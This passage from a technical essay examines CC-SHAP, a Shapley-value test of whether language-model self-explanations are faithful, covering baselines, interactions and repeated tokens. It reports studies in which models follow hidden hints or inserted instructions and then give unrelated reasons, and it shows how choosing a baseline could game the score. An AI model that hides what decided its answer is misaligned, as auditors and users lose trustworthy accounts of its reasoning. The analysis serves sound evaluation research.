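| OR | Debts, then income | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| OR | Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last fact added gets all the credit under AND, and the first gets it under OR. Averaging over the orders produces the same attributions in both cases.

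If the model explains that both facts were needed, and the explanation depends equally on the two, its attribution is also (1/2, 1/2). The score is then a perfect 1 under either rule, although the explanation is false under OR. An explanation that either fact was enough could also score 1 under both rules, but it would be false under AND. The difference matters to the applicant because paying off the debts would reverse the decision under AND but not under OR.

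With more inputs, more functions can share the same attributions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) notes that the Shapley value is the only attribution with all four of the properties that Parcalabescu and Frank rely on. Two of these fix the result in the loan example, because efficiency requires the values to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses a function that equals 1 when at least *k* of its *n* inputs are present. By the same reasoning, each input gets 1/*n* whatever *k* is. With five inputs, each gets 0.2 whether the model needs one, three or all five.

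A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, restated in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), shows why AND and OR give the same Shapley values. Any output breaks down into the effects of single inputs and the extra effects of inputs acting together, and the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the inputs involved. Under AND, neither fact has an effect alone and their joint effect is 1, so each gets 1/2. Under OR, each fact has an effect of 1 alone, but together they produce 1 rather than 2, so their joint effect is −1 and each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

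Shapley values can also mislead about how much each input matters. In an example from *Shapley Sets* (2023), the output is $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where all three inputs equal 1 and have an average of 0. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, but resetting $X_2$ or $X_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while resetting $X_1$ lowers it by only 1. An explanation that called the three equally important would match the attribution but mislead anyone who wanted to know how changing one input would affect the output.

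Reporting joint effects separately would distinguish AND from OR in the loan case, since the joint effect is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. But this doesn't always work. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* points out that for a majority vote, the Shapley interaction index, a standard measure of joint effects, is zero for every pair of inputs even though the inputs interact. Related impossibility theorems cover attributions for much more general models.

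### Matching inputs, different pathways

An explanation can depend on the same input words as the answer, in the same proportions, and still describe a process the model didn't use to reach that answer. In the lobster example, a model might reject "Lobsters live in the mountains" because the two nouns rarely appear together in its training text. When asked why, it might then retrieve the fact that lobsters are marine animals. Agreement could be high because both outputs depend on "lobsters" and "mountains", even though the model didn't use that fact to make its choice.

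Parcalabescu and Frank suggest more generally that a model trained to imitate answers and explanations might produce them through different internal pathways, which might not even share parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues had the same worry about T5, since they thought a large enough model could learn to write good labels and rationales without sharing information between the two tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank add that shared parameters can also produce contradictory answers. They conclude that nobody can judge a self-explanation without looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how far the two pathways may differ before the explanation stops counting as faithful.

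An explanation produced through a separate pathway can still be true if the model has information about how it reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models lack this information and generate an explanation in the same way as an answer. If they are right, some agreement would arise simply because both outputs concern the same question. Similarly, two students who answer an exam question independently rely on many of the same words in it, even though neither can report how the other reasoned.

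### Faithful explanations with low agreement

Some ordinary explanations cast doubt on the claim that faithful explanations must show agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied free-text explanations because highlighting words in the prompt often can't justify an answer. The prompt may lack the necessary knowledge, so the explanation has to supply it.

An example in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* suggests that an explanation can be faithful without such agreement, although the paper treats agreement as necessary. The system had to decide which of two sentences was against common sense, "Coffee stimulates people" or "Coffee depresses people". It chose the second and explained that coffee contains caffeine and is a popular stimulant. One of the commonsense statements it had selected was "Coffee contains caffeine", so the explanation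 may well be faithful. But "caffeine" in the explanation presumably depends mostly on the word "coffee", whereas the answer depends on "stimulates" and "depresses", because "coffee" appears in both sentences and does little to decide between them.

Explanations that discuss rejected options have a similar problem. Suppose a question has four options and the model chooses (B) after comparing them all. The wording of the other three slightly lowers the probability of (B), so the answer's ratios for the four options are −0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.1. An explanation with one sentence about each option might have a ratio of 0.25 for each, which would give it a score of 0.28. If the model instead left out the comparisons and wrote only about the merits of (B), and the text depended only on that option's wording, the score would be 0.97.

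Making an explanation easier to read can also lower its score. Suppose ten tokens of an explanation state the real reason and have the same ratios as the answer, (0.8, 0.2, 0). Another thirty tokens restate the question in simpler words and depend only on the third part of the prompt. The explanation's average ratios are then (0.2, 0.05, 0.75), and agreement drops from 1 to 0.27, although the added text contains nothing false.

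Finally, almost every explanation is a summary. If an answer depends equally on ten words and an accurate explanation covers the facts behind three of them, the agreement score is about 0.55. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often mistake this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They say that a model's computation is spread over many components, so turning it into a linear story necessarily loses detail.

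Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 chains of thought per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples that followed a hint would also mention it. For a professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at 16 samples for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that many of the explanations that omitted it were merely incomplete.

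A 0.89 chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts is weak evidence about any single explanation, because that chance rises with the number of attempts. A model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its explanations would also reach 0.89. And an auditor who asks whether the professor influenced the answer needs to know about the omission, whether or not it counts as unfaithful. Still, no short explanation can mention every influence, so a definition of faithfulness that short explanations can meet must allow summaries. Under such a definition, some faithful explanations will have only moderate agreement.

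### Agreement between reasons

Someone could defend the necessity claim by applying it to reasons instead of tokens. On this view, a faithful explanation may depend on individual words to different degrees than the answer does, but it must cite the same reasons. This fits the ordinary meaning of "faithful" much better, but it would require several things that CC-SHAP doesn't provide.

An evaluator would first have to define the reasons and assign parts of the prompt to each, since different groupings can give different Shapley values. Deleting words from the prompt cannot remove reasons that come from the model's own knowledge, such as the fact that coffee contains caffeine in the coffee question, so measuring their contribution would require intervening in the model. The evaluator would also have to distinguish sentences that give a reason from those that reject an alternative or help the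 reader, and specify how much a summary may leave out.

Most of this involves interpreting the explanation, which CC-SHAP was designed to avoid. After identifying the reasons an explanation cites, one can compare them directly with the measured causes of the answer, as methods that check an explanation's content do. Agreement between two attributions would then add little. Moving to reasons also wouldn't solve the loan problem, because both rules use the same two reasons, income and debts.

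Reliably accurate explanations must still meet a weaker requirement, which is that they change when a change in the prompt alters the reasons they report. A hint that an explanation correctly reports must therefore have some influence on that explanation. But the hint's share of the influence on the explanation need not match its share of the influence on the answer, and cosine similarity compares those shares.

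Even this requirement applies only to a model's explanations across many prompts, because a single explanation can be accurate by luck. A model might attribute every answer to "the professor's suggestion", whatever the prompt contains. That explanation is correct whenever a professor's suggestion did decide the answer. But the prompt has no effect on the explanation, so the agreement score is undefined. A low or undefined score may be a good reason to distrust the model's explanations in general, but it doesn't show that a particular one is false.

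### Do faithfulness tests suit self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a broader objection in their 2026 position paper. They argue that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness, among which they include Parcalabescu and Frank's work, are not suitable for self-explanations. They say many of these methods rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and that none of the three holds for language models.

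- *Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, and models that make different predictions reason differently.* Herrewijnen and colleagues object that one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt on different runs.
- *On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.* But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and so can asking it for an explanation.
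- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.* Here the objection is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models continue to predict a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expresses one.

Random variation between runs is a minor problem for CC-SHAP because its score is based on token probabilities. It would matter more when judging the model's explanations in general from a single sample. Sensitivity to small edits is more serious, since every coalition is an edited prompt. If deleting a comma changes the answer, the comma gets a large attribution, but no sensible explanation would mention it.

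The third assumption describes CC-SHAP only in part. Shapley values account for interactions between words, but they reduce each word's effect to one number, which is why AND and OR look the same. The point about knowledge from training is harder to answer. If a model would give the same answer with most of the prompt missing, the question's words have little effect. The ratios don't show this, so the agreement score compares two minor influences and misses the main one, the model's knowledge from training.

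Herrewijnen and colleagues would still consider it a sign of unfaithfulness if an explanation attributes an answer to particular words and the answer stays the same when those words are removed. Unlike an agreement score, this test uses the claims made in the explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's explanation as a set of arguments for and against a diagnosis, and evaluate them without assuming that they reveal how the model reached its conclusion. This works when the reader can check the arguments independently. It helps less when someone needs to know whether a hint or a hidden trigger decided the answer, because the model could give a sound argument for the diagnosis either way. Herrewijnen and colleagues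 accept this limit, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and describing actionability as a complement to faithfulness. A faithfulness test is therefore still needed, and they do not offer a new one.

### The four combinations

The score is meant to catch cases where an explanation is unfaithful and agreement is low. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely example. The researchers asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. In one version, the sentence told the model to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans. The insertions reduced the share of lists containing the expected name from more than 99% to between 8 and 26%, depending on the model. When asked why the name was missing, the models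 acknowledged the inserted reason in only 1 to 18% of cases. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, for example that Einstein overshadowed other scientists.

If the inserted sentence is counted as part of the prompt, it caused the omission but probably contributed much less to the substitute explanation. The table shows only expected agreement, because Hao and colleagues did not compute an agreement score and the other examples are hypothetical.

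| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | The model follows the professor's hint and says so. | The model follows the professor's hint and writes that it set the hint aside. |
| Low agreement | The model compares four options, chooses (B), and explains why it rejected the other three. | The model leaves out Einstein because of an inserted instruction and writes that he overshadowed other scientists. |

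## How the stand-in for a missing word changes the score

A prompt with words missing is a different prompt to a language model. The Shapley formula doesn't specify what that prompt should be, so the researcher has to choose a stand-in for the missing words, called a baseline. This choice alone can move an agreement score from 0 to 1.

### What can replace a word

Suppose a coalition keeps only "Lobsters" and "mountains" from the sentence "Lobsters live in the mountains". The researcher has several options for the rest:

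- **Deletion.** The model gets "Lobsters mountains". *TokenSHAP* (2024), a method for scoring the tokens of a prompt, leaves tokens out in this way. Deletion can also change a statement instead of leaving a gap. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for tables written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50", which can turn into "Age: 0" when the "5" goes. It therefore deletes whole fields, such as the age entry, at once.
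- **A mask token.** Some models learn in training to treat a special token as a gap to be filled. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, put such a token in place of each removed word. Many models that write text from left to right have no mask token.
- **A padding token.** This token normally fills up short texts so that a model can process several texts of equal length together.
- **A blank or a punctuation mark.** With an ellipsis, the model gets "Lobsters ... mountains".
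- **A neutral word.** Someone picks a replacement for each word, such as "animals" for "lobsters".
- **An average over other texts.** The researcher fills the gaps with words from many other texts and averages the outputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers an average output easier to interpret than the output for a single alternative input, which "can be arbitrary". But someone still has to choose the texts and a way of drawing words from them. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways: at random, to fit the other words, or according to a causal model of the data.

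The choice of stand-in changes what the attribution measures. Deleting "lobsters" measures what the word adds compared with no word, while using "animals" as the baseline measures only what the model does differently for lobsters than for animals in general. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which studies a simple type of neural network, observes that most research had focused on computing Shapley values and neglected the baseline, even though nobody can interpret the values correctly without it.

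### The baseline in CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank write that they mask tokens, but they don't name the stand-in or compare alternatives. Their method, CC-SHAP, extends SHAP. When a user supplies a language model and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), SHAP's source code uses "..." as the default stand-in and replaces any run of missing tokens with a single ellipsis. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, an example using GPT-2, also sets the stand-in to "...". CC-SHAP therefore probably uses an ellipsis, unless Parcalabescu and Frank changed the default.

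Writers use an ellipsis to trail off or to shorten a quotation, and a model may respond to those meanings even when the ellipsis only marks missing words. A whole run of missing tokens becomes one ellipsis, so "Lobsters ... mountains" could also stand for a sentence with thirty words missing. According to its documentation, SHAP's text masker returns only one version of each masked text, so the effects of the stand-in aren't averaged out over several versions. The user can also change the stand-in in shapiq, another Python library.

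Two studies can thus report "CC-SHAP" with different baselines. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) used the padding token as its baseline. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 averaged 0.97 on 20 phishing emails and 0.98 on 20 legitimate ones. Parcalabescu and Frank's averages for the same model's post-hoc explanations were between −0.14 and −0.04 on five tasks.

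The tasks, the prompts and the method of estimating Shapley values also differed, so the stand-in may not be the main reason for this gap. The padding token doesn't push every model towards 1, since WizardLM-2-7B averaged only 0.12 on the phishing emails and 0.19 on the legitimate ones. Nobody can compare the two sets of scores until someone runs both stand-ins on the same prompts with everything else unchanged, which would show how much the choice of stand-in matters.

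### Many Shapley values for one model

Shapley values are unique only after someone has fixed *v*(*S*), the output for each coalition *S*. Researchers often justify the values by this uniqueness, but they have defined *v*(*S*) for machine-learning models in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reviewed these definitions in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and found that they give "very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

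One of these definitions, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, replaces each absent input with its value in a chosen alternative input, the baseline. Random Baseline Shapley averages the attributions over many baselines. Conditional Shapley values, which use only alternatives that match the inputs still present, can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi also examined the related method Integrated Gradients, which moves all inputs gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the effects of the small changes.

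They proved that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients are each unique, but under different sets of axioms. Four axioms appear in both sets. Three correspond to the additivity, dummy and symmetry properties, and the fourth requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the attributions unchanged. The remaining axiom differs:

- For Baseline Shapley, if raising an input never lowers the output, then raising that input must not lower its attribution.
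- For Integrated Gradients, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input must get credit in proportion to its size.

Suppose the output is $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the inputs are 5 and 1, and the baseline is zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 of this to the first input and 36 to the second, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216 and satisfy the axioms of the method that produced them, and there is no reason in the model to prefer one pair to the other.

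Baseline Shapley doesn't specify which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful because the baseline can reflect what the reader wants to know. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to hear only about things that can be changed. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to other inputs, such as education.

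The same choice could be harmful in an audit. Age would get zero attribution for both the answer and the explanation, however strongly the model relied on it, so concealing the role of age in the explanation would not lower the agreement score. Sundararajan and Najmi also acknowledge that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another, and suggest averaging over several when that happens.

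### One model, opposite verdicts

A small example shows how much the score can change. Suppose the answer's output is $x_1+x_2$, the explanation's output is $x_1-x_2$, and both inputs equal 1. Because both outputs are weighted sums, an input's Shapley value is its weight (1 or −1) times the difference between its actual and baseline values.

| Baseline | Attribution for the answer | Attribution for the explanation | Agreement |
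|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, prompt, answer and explanation, yet the scores range from the lowest possible to the highest.

In a real prompt, $x_1$ might be the evidence for (B) in the question and $x_2$ a professor's hint towards (B). Both make the answer (B) more likely. The explanation uses only the evidence, and the hint makes that text less likely, because a model given a hint will sometimes write about it instead. If the stand-in removes the hint completely, the baseline value of $x_2$ is 0, and the score shows that the hint affected the two outputs in opposite ways. But if the stand-in replaces "a professor" with "a teacher", and a teacher's hint affects the model just as much, the baseline value is effectively 1 and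 the score no longer shows the disagreement.

Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include. Averaging the attributions for the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1, 0.5) for the answer and (1, −0.5) for the explanation, and their agreement is 0.6. Adding (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the average brings the agreement back to 0.

### Using the same baseline on both sides

A defender of the score might reply that an odd baseline affects both attributions equally, so comparing them cancels its effect. Parcalabescu and Frank recognise that Shapley values depend on the model's output for the empty prompt, and give this as one reason for converting the values to ratios.

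But the example already used the same baseline on both sides. The ratios don't help, because for the baseline (0, 0) they are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which still give a score of 0. The general formula shows what does cancel. Let $w_j$ be the weight of input *j* for the answer, $u_j$ its weight for the explanation, and $d_j$ the distance between its actual value and its baseline value. If both outputs are weighted sums, the agreement is

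$$\frac{\sum_j w_j u_j d_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 d_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2 d_j^2}}$$

Halving every input's distance from the baseline doesn't change the score, so the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same result. But if a new baseline shortens one input's distance and not another's, the score depends more on the input whose distance stayed the same. The choice of baseline therefore determines how much each word counts in the comparison, even when the answer and explanation attributions use the same baseline.

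Using one stand-in throughout the prompt doesn't make the distances equal. Replacing "the" with an ellipsis probably changes little, while replacing "mountains" changes a lot. The same stand-in may also affect the answer and the explanation differently. The model's input for the explanation includes its own answer, which may help it recover the word the ellipsis replaced. If the hint's baseline value were 0 for the answer but effectively 1 for the explanation, the attributions would be (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the score would be 0.71.

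The defender is right if the explanation's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the answer's output, because the two attributions are then proportional under any baseline and the score is always 1. A sixty-token explanation is unlikely to meet this condition.

### A defence from financial text

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, defend Baseline Shapley on different grounds. They asked whether its attributions for financial text agree with what experts in the field would expect, and wrote these expectations down as axioms. Under one axiom, a word must not get a negative attribution if replacing the baseline word with it never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text contains. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because it averages the effects of these replacements, and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative.

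Chen and Guo illustrate this with FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text as positive, neutral or negative. Its sentiment score, the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", was 0.94 for a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. Their baseline sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. "Strong" got an attribution of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores, and nearly all of it goes to "strong", the word an expert would pick.

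Chen and Guo argue that a method which behaves well where experts know what to expect deserves more trust in less clear cases. This is a reasonable argument for using Baseline Shapley to explain a sentiment score, provided readers know the baseline, but it doesn't help with choosing the baseline. Chen and Guo note that "strong" is clearly more positive than "weak" but hard to rank against "solid". With "solid" as the baseline, the axiom might not apply to "strong" at all.

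The axiom also doesn't prevent a comparison between two attributions from changing with the baseline. In the example above, the answer never falls when $x_2$ rises, so the attributions to $x_2$ of 1 under the baseline (0, 0) and 0 under (0, 1) both satisfy the axiom. The explanation never rises when $x_2$ rises, so its attributions to $x_2$ of −1 and 0 satisfy the mirror image of the axiom. The agreement still changes from 0 to 1 between the two baselines.

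The approach also depends on knowing how a word should affect the output. An analyst knows that "strong" should make a report sound more positive, but no expert knows how much "mountains" in a question should raise the probability of "marine" in an explanation. A neutral baseline is also harder to find, because an explanation has a separate output for each token, whereas Chen and Guo needed a sentence that was neutral for only one sentiment score.

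### What an auditor can do

An auditor should fix the baseline before seeing any scores, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can produce almost any result. For any model, if the baseline differs from the prompt in only one word, all the other words get an attribution of zero, and the score is exactly 1 or −1 unless the changed word has no net effect on one of the two outputs. A developer could therefore get a perfect score by finding one word that makes both the answer and the explanation more likely.

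The auditor can also check whether the stand-in removes the suspected influence. For the professor's hint, the auditor would replace only the hint and compare the model's answers with its answers to a prompt that never contained it. If the model still chooses (B) more often with the stand-in, part of the hint's effect remains in the baseline, and the score will understate that effect.

Because several baselines may be equally defensible, the auditor should report the score under each one, for example deletion, an ellipsis, a padding token and a neutral rewrite. The individual scores are more informative than their average, which would hide a score of 0 under one baseline and 1 under another. Using the same coalitions for every baseline makes it easier to tell the baseline's effect from sampling error. However, running four baselines takes about four times as long as running one.

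If the pass mark is 0.8 and an explanation scores 0.9 with deletion but 0.3 with an ellipsis, the auditor should record the result as inconclusive instead of choosing the score that seems more plausible. The auditor must also fix the list of baselines in advance, since a developer could otherwise add strange ones until a low score looked inconclusive. Even a score that stays above 0.8 with every baseline may reflect a weakness they share, because each can produce prompts unlike any the model normally sees.

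## How repeated and related words distort agreement

A Shapley calculation removes and restores tokens one at a time, as if they were independent, but words in ordinary writing rarely are. "Los" nearly always comes with "Angeles", a name recurs each time the writer mentions the person, and a fact in the body of a report often appears again in the summary. When several words carry the same information, the model may get it from any of them, and how the calculation divides credit among them affects the agreement score.

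In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in long documents with text, charts and tables. In one report, the share of voters who had noticed more mudslinging than in past elections appeared in a chart and a sentence on one page, then in another chart and sentence 27 pages later. Of 154 benchmark questions, 19.5% needed a fact that also appeared outside the place listed as its source. Human reviewers' checks suggested that the true share was closer to a third. Short exam questions probably contain fewer repeated facts, but their words are still related by grammar and topic.

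### Two ways to treat an absent word

When a related word is missing, should the remaining words count as evidence about it? Interventional Shapley values ignore that evidence and replace the absent word regardless of the others. Conditional Shapley values infer the absent word from those that remain. If "Angeles" is missing after "Los", an interventional calculation might put in any word at all, while a conditional one would put "Angeles" back nearly every time. (Researchers also call the two kinds marginal and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold.)

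Let *f* be the model's output, $x_S$ the words that a coalition *S* keeps, and $X_{\bar S}$ the words that might fill the other places. The two definitions of the coalition's output are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional average draws the absent words from their usual distribution, while the conditional average draws them only from prompts that contain the kept words. CC-SHAP is interventional because it masks a word the same way whatever other words are present.

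Suppose two words always have the same value, which is 0 on average and 1 in this prompt. The answer's output equals the value of word 1, and the explanation's output equals the value of word 2.

| | Neither word | Word 1 only | Word 2 only | Both words | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Explanation, interventional | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
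| Answer, conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Explanation, conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |

Both agreement values are correct. The interventional agreement is 0 because the answer and the explanation depend on different inputs, so changing only word 1 would change the answer but not the explanation. The conditional agreement is 1 because the two outputs carry the same information in every prompt that actually occurs.

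Which score misleads an auditor depends on what the words are. If the prompt names a doctor twice, the answer may depend on one mention and the explanation on the other. The explanation "I chose this because Dr Patel recommended it" is still accurate, so a score of 0 is misleading. But suppose word 1 is a professor's hint towards (B), word 2 is the evidence for (B), and professors in the available data only hint at answers the evidence supports. If the model follows the hint but cites only the evidence, the conditional score is a perfect 1, even though an auditor would want to catch the omission.

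This can happen even when the words don't match perfectly. If their values follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the conditional attributions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the agreement is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.8, the agreement rises to 0.92. The interventional agreement is 0 in both cases.

### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP's original theory used conditional values, but these are hard to compute, so its software approximated them by drawing absent features independently of the present ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was right and the theory wrong. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the inputs to a program. Features in the world may cause one another or share a cause, but the program's output depends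 only on its inputs, and an experimenter can set any of those by hand. Setting one input by hand breaks its link to the others, so the absent inputs should keep their usual distribution.

Janzing and colleagues support this with a similar example, in which conditional values give credit to an input that the function ignores. In a simulation with two features, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* found that conditional values ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of 500 data points.

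Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values. They trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then trained it further to reduce its dependence on the field for sex. The two versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero in the second. Conditional values were similar for both versions. Other fields can reveal a person's sex, so a model can keep its bias without using the field for sex. Conditional values likewise cannot separate the answer from the explanation in the two-word example, because the two outputs are equal in every real prompt.

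Frye and colleagues also object that interventional values require running the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record for a husband who has never married.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Conditional values require a model of how the features are related, which for *d* features can mean estimating 2<sup>*d*</sup> distributions. For a prompt, a second language model could fill in the removed words, but the attributions would then also depend on that model's guesses. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance.

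In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that interventional and conditional attributions suit different purposes. In one test, they ranked the features of loan applicants by importance and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. In another test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they found more of those genes with the conditional ranking.

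The loan test favours interventional values by design, since it measures what happens when someone changes the inputs, but an auditor's question is similar. Faithfulness concerns what produced this model's answer, not what one could have predicted from related words, so interventional values are the better starting point for an agreement score. But they treat two mentions of the same reason as two different reasons. Later work, including *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), has looked for a compromise, mainly to avoid unrealistic inputs, but this wouldn't show whether two related words express one reason or two.

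### Adding causal knowledge

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) argues that measuring importance requires knowing what causes what. In its example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and a large breakfast both raise the reading. One breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes, but when the reading is high, learning that the breakfast was large makes diabetes seem less likely because the breakfast accounts for the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative contribution, which a reader could mistake for a protective effect.

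Their remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the other features. It observes the feature under study, $X_j$, but sets the others by intervention, written do(*S*), which cuts them off from their usual causes. With *Y* as the outcome and *n* features,

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\mathrm{do}(S)]\bigr)$$

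If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, the reading no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that every feature the causal graph separates from the outcome also gets a value of zero.

The method requires a known causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, and it loses the symmetry and efficiency properties. It also describes the process that generated the data more than any particular model, although Martin and Haufe say that one could use a model's output as *Y*. It assumes that each variable keeps the same meaning throughout the data. Word positions in a prompt don't meet this condition, since the fifth word may be "professor" in one prompt and "the" in the next.

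Using cc-Shapley does not settle the two-word example either. Suppose word 2 is a copy of word 1, and *Y* is the model's output. The cc-Shapley values are then (1, 1/2) for the answer and (1/2, 1/2) for the explanation, and their agreement is 0.95. The answer's values add up to 1.5, although the output rose by only 1. Word 2 still gets credit for the answer because observing it reveals as much as observing word 1.

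Another causal method gives a different result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, in linear models, causal Shapley values equal interventional ones when two features share a common cause. If the writer's intention produced both words, the agreement would therefore be 0 again. The result depends on why the words match, which may not be clear from the prompt alone.

### Splitting a word or repeating a fact

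The number of tokens in a word is largely arbitrary and depends on the tokenizer. *diagNNose* (2020) notes that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a language model, keeps "confuse" whole but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses". CC-SHAP treats each extra token as another feature. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate feature can change the credit given to every feature, not just the one it duplicates.

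Suppose a model rejects a loan application only if the application mentions both a low income and large debts, but the model's explanation depends only on the debts. The explanation then leaves out half of the reason.

| How the prompt states the debts | Answer (income; debts) | Explanation (income; debts) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | (1/2; 1/2) | (0; 1) | 0.71 |
| Two tokens, both needed | (1/3; 1/3, 1/3) | (0; 1/2, 1/2) | 0.82 |
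| Two mentions, either enough | (2/3; 1/6, 1/6) | (0; 1/2, 1/2) | 0.33 |

When the model needs all three tokens, the AND rule gives each a third of the credit. When the prompt mentions the debts twice, income gets the credit in the two thirds of orderings where it doesn't come first. Splitting the word raises the total credit for the debts from 1/2 to 2/3, while repeating the fact lowers it to 1/3. The explanation omits income in all three cases, but it would pass an agreement threshold of 0.8 only when the word is split.

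Cosine similarity also gives less weight to facts that are spread over many tokens. If both attributions divide a fact's credit evenly among *k* tokens, that fact adds only 1/*k* as much to the dot product as it would with a single token. Suppose an answer depends equally on a hint and a piece of evidence, but the explanation depends only on the evidence. If the hint and the evidence are one token each, the cosine similarity is 0.71. If the hint is longer and its credit is spread evenly over ten tokens, the similarity rises to 0.95, which makes the hint's omission from the explanation harder to detect.

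*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same dilution in models with many related features. Each of these features may get so little credit that it falls to the bottom of the ranking, while less useful but independent features rise.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in real documents using ContextCite, which estimates each passage's importance from random deletions. When the input contained a copy of the relevant fact, the passage listed as its source scored about a third as much as such passages did without a copy, and its average rank was 13 instead of 2.7. The combined score of all the passages stating the fact was about the same as a single passage's score when there were no copies. Redundancy divides the credit much as it does with Shapley values,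 although ContextCite does not compute them.

### Grouping tokens into phrases or facts

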